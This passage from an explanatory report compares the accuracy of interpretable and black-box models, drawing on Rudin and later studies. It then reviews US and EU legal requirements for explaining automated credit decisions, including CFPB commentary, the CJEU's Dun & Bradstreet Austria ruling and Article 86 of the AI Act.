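*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) sets out the usual reply that simple models are often less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, particularly when the data is a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and their most accurate final models were sparse.

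Later evidence supports a weaker version of Rudin's claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and others on 16 biomedical and pharmaceutical tasks. Complicated models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. The paper also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

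Bo and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy can vary widely. When they used their single formula to predict house prices directly, its average error was $145,100, about 10% more than the random forest's $132,500. Adjusting the formula for larger houses reduced the error to $139,800. For heart disease, the random forest was right 85.4% of the time but the single formula only 69.9%, so the formula made about twice as many mistakes. Adding exceptions raised its accuracy only to 70.6%. These formulas used only four features and came from a method for explaining models, so a thorough search for a good simple model might have found a more accurate one.

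Interpretable models can be nonlinear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The best at predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which add up a curve for each input. Methods that explicitly aimed for sparse models took significantly longer to train. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tables that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched gradient boosting on two of them. The network uses sparse autoencoders, so Korznikov and colleagues' doubts about the features these autoencoders find may apply to it too.

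Rudin's proposal is therefore realistic for a lender with tables of income and payment records, and worth trying before building anything more complicated. It is much less useful for large language models, which have no known interpretable version. A readable model removes the risk that the explanation describes something other than the model, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the apartment study showed.

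Rudin also proposed a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### What the law requires

US and EU rules on explaining credit decisions don't go as far as Rudin's proposals, but they affect how short an explanation can be. US lenders who refuse credit must give the principal reasons or tell applicants how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant." It cites no evidence for this, and Ramon's respondents preferred six factors to three, although people can want more reasons than they can use.

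The commentary is stricter about which reasons a lender gives. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and a lender who uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. A list of three points in the applicant's favour would not be a lawful explanation of a refusal. One acceptable way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below theirs. If seven factors counted equally against an applicant, a careful lender might have to list all seven, because a list of four would leave out three that mattered just as much.

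But lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and can give a reason such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. This keeps the notice short, but the applicant may have to guess which way a factor counted, as many of Xuan and colleagues' participants did.

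EU law has no comparable guideline of four reasons. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The credit company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked what the company had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

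The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its model even if the model is complicated. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so that they can challenge the decision.

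Rudin had worried that the GDPR did not make clear whether explanations must be accurate, complete or faithful. The judgment's words "actually applied" imply that some degree of faithfulness is required, and an explanation that named income when the model used postcode would be hard to defend. But the court did not specify how closely a simplified account must match the model, or which details a company may omit.

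The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. The evidence that counterfactual explanations help people understand a model is mixed, and Xuan and colleagues' participants often read too much into them. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

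Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and draw on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. People have this right only if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could apply when a loan officer follows a model's recommendation. Article 86 doesn't specify how many reasons an explanation must give or how accurately it must reflect the model.

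It is less certain when people can start using this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the regulation moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that category, so the change probably delays its use too, although the individual's right is separate from the duties of the companies that build and use the systems. Meanwhile, applicants who face automated credit decisions in the EU can rely on the GDPR.
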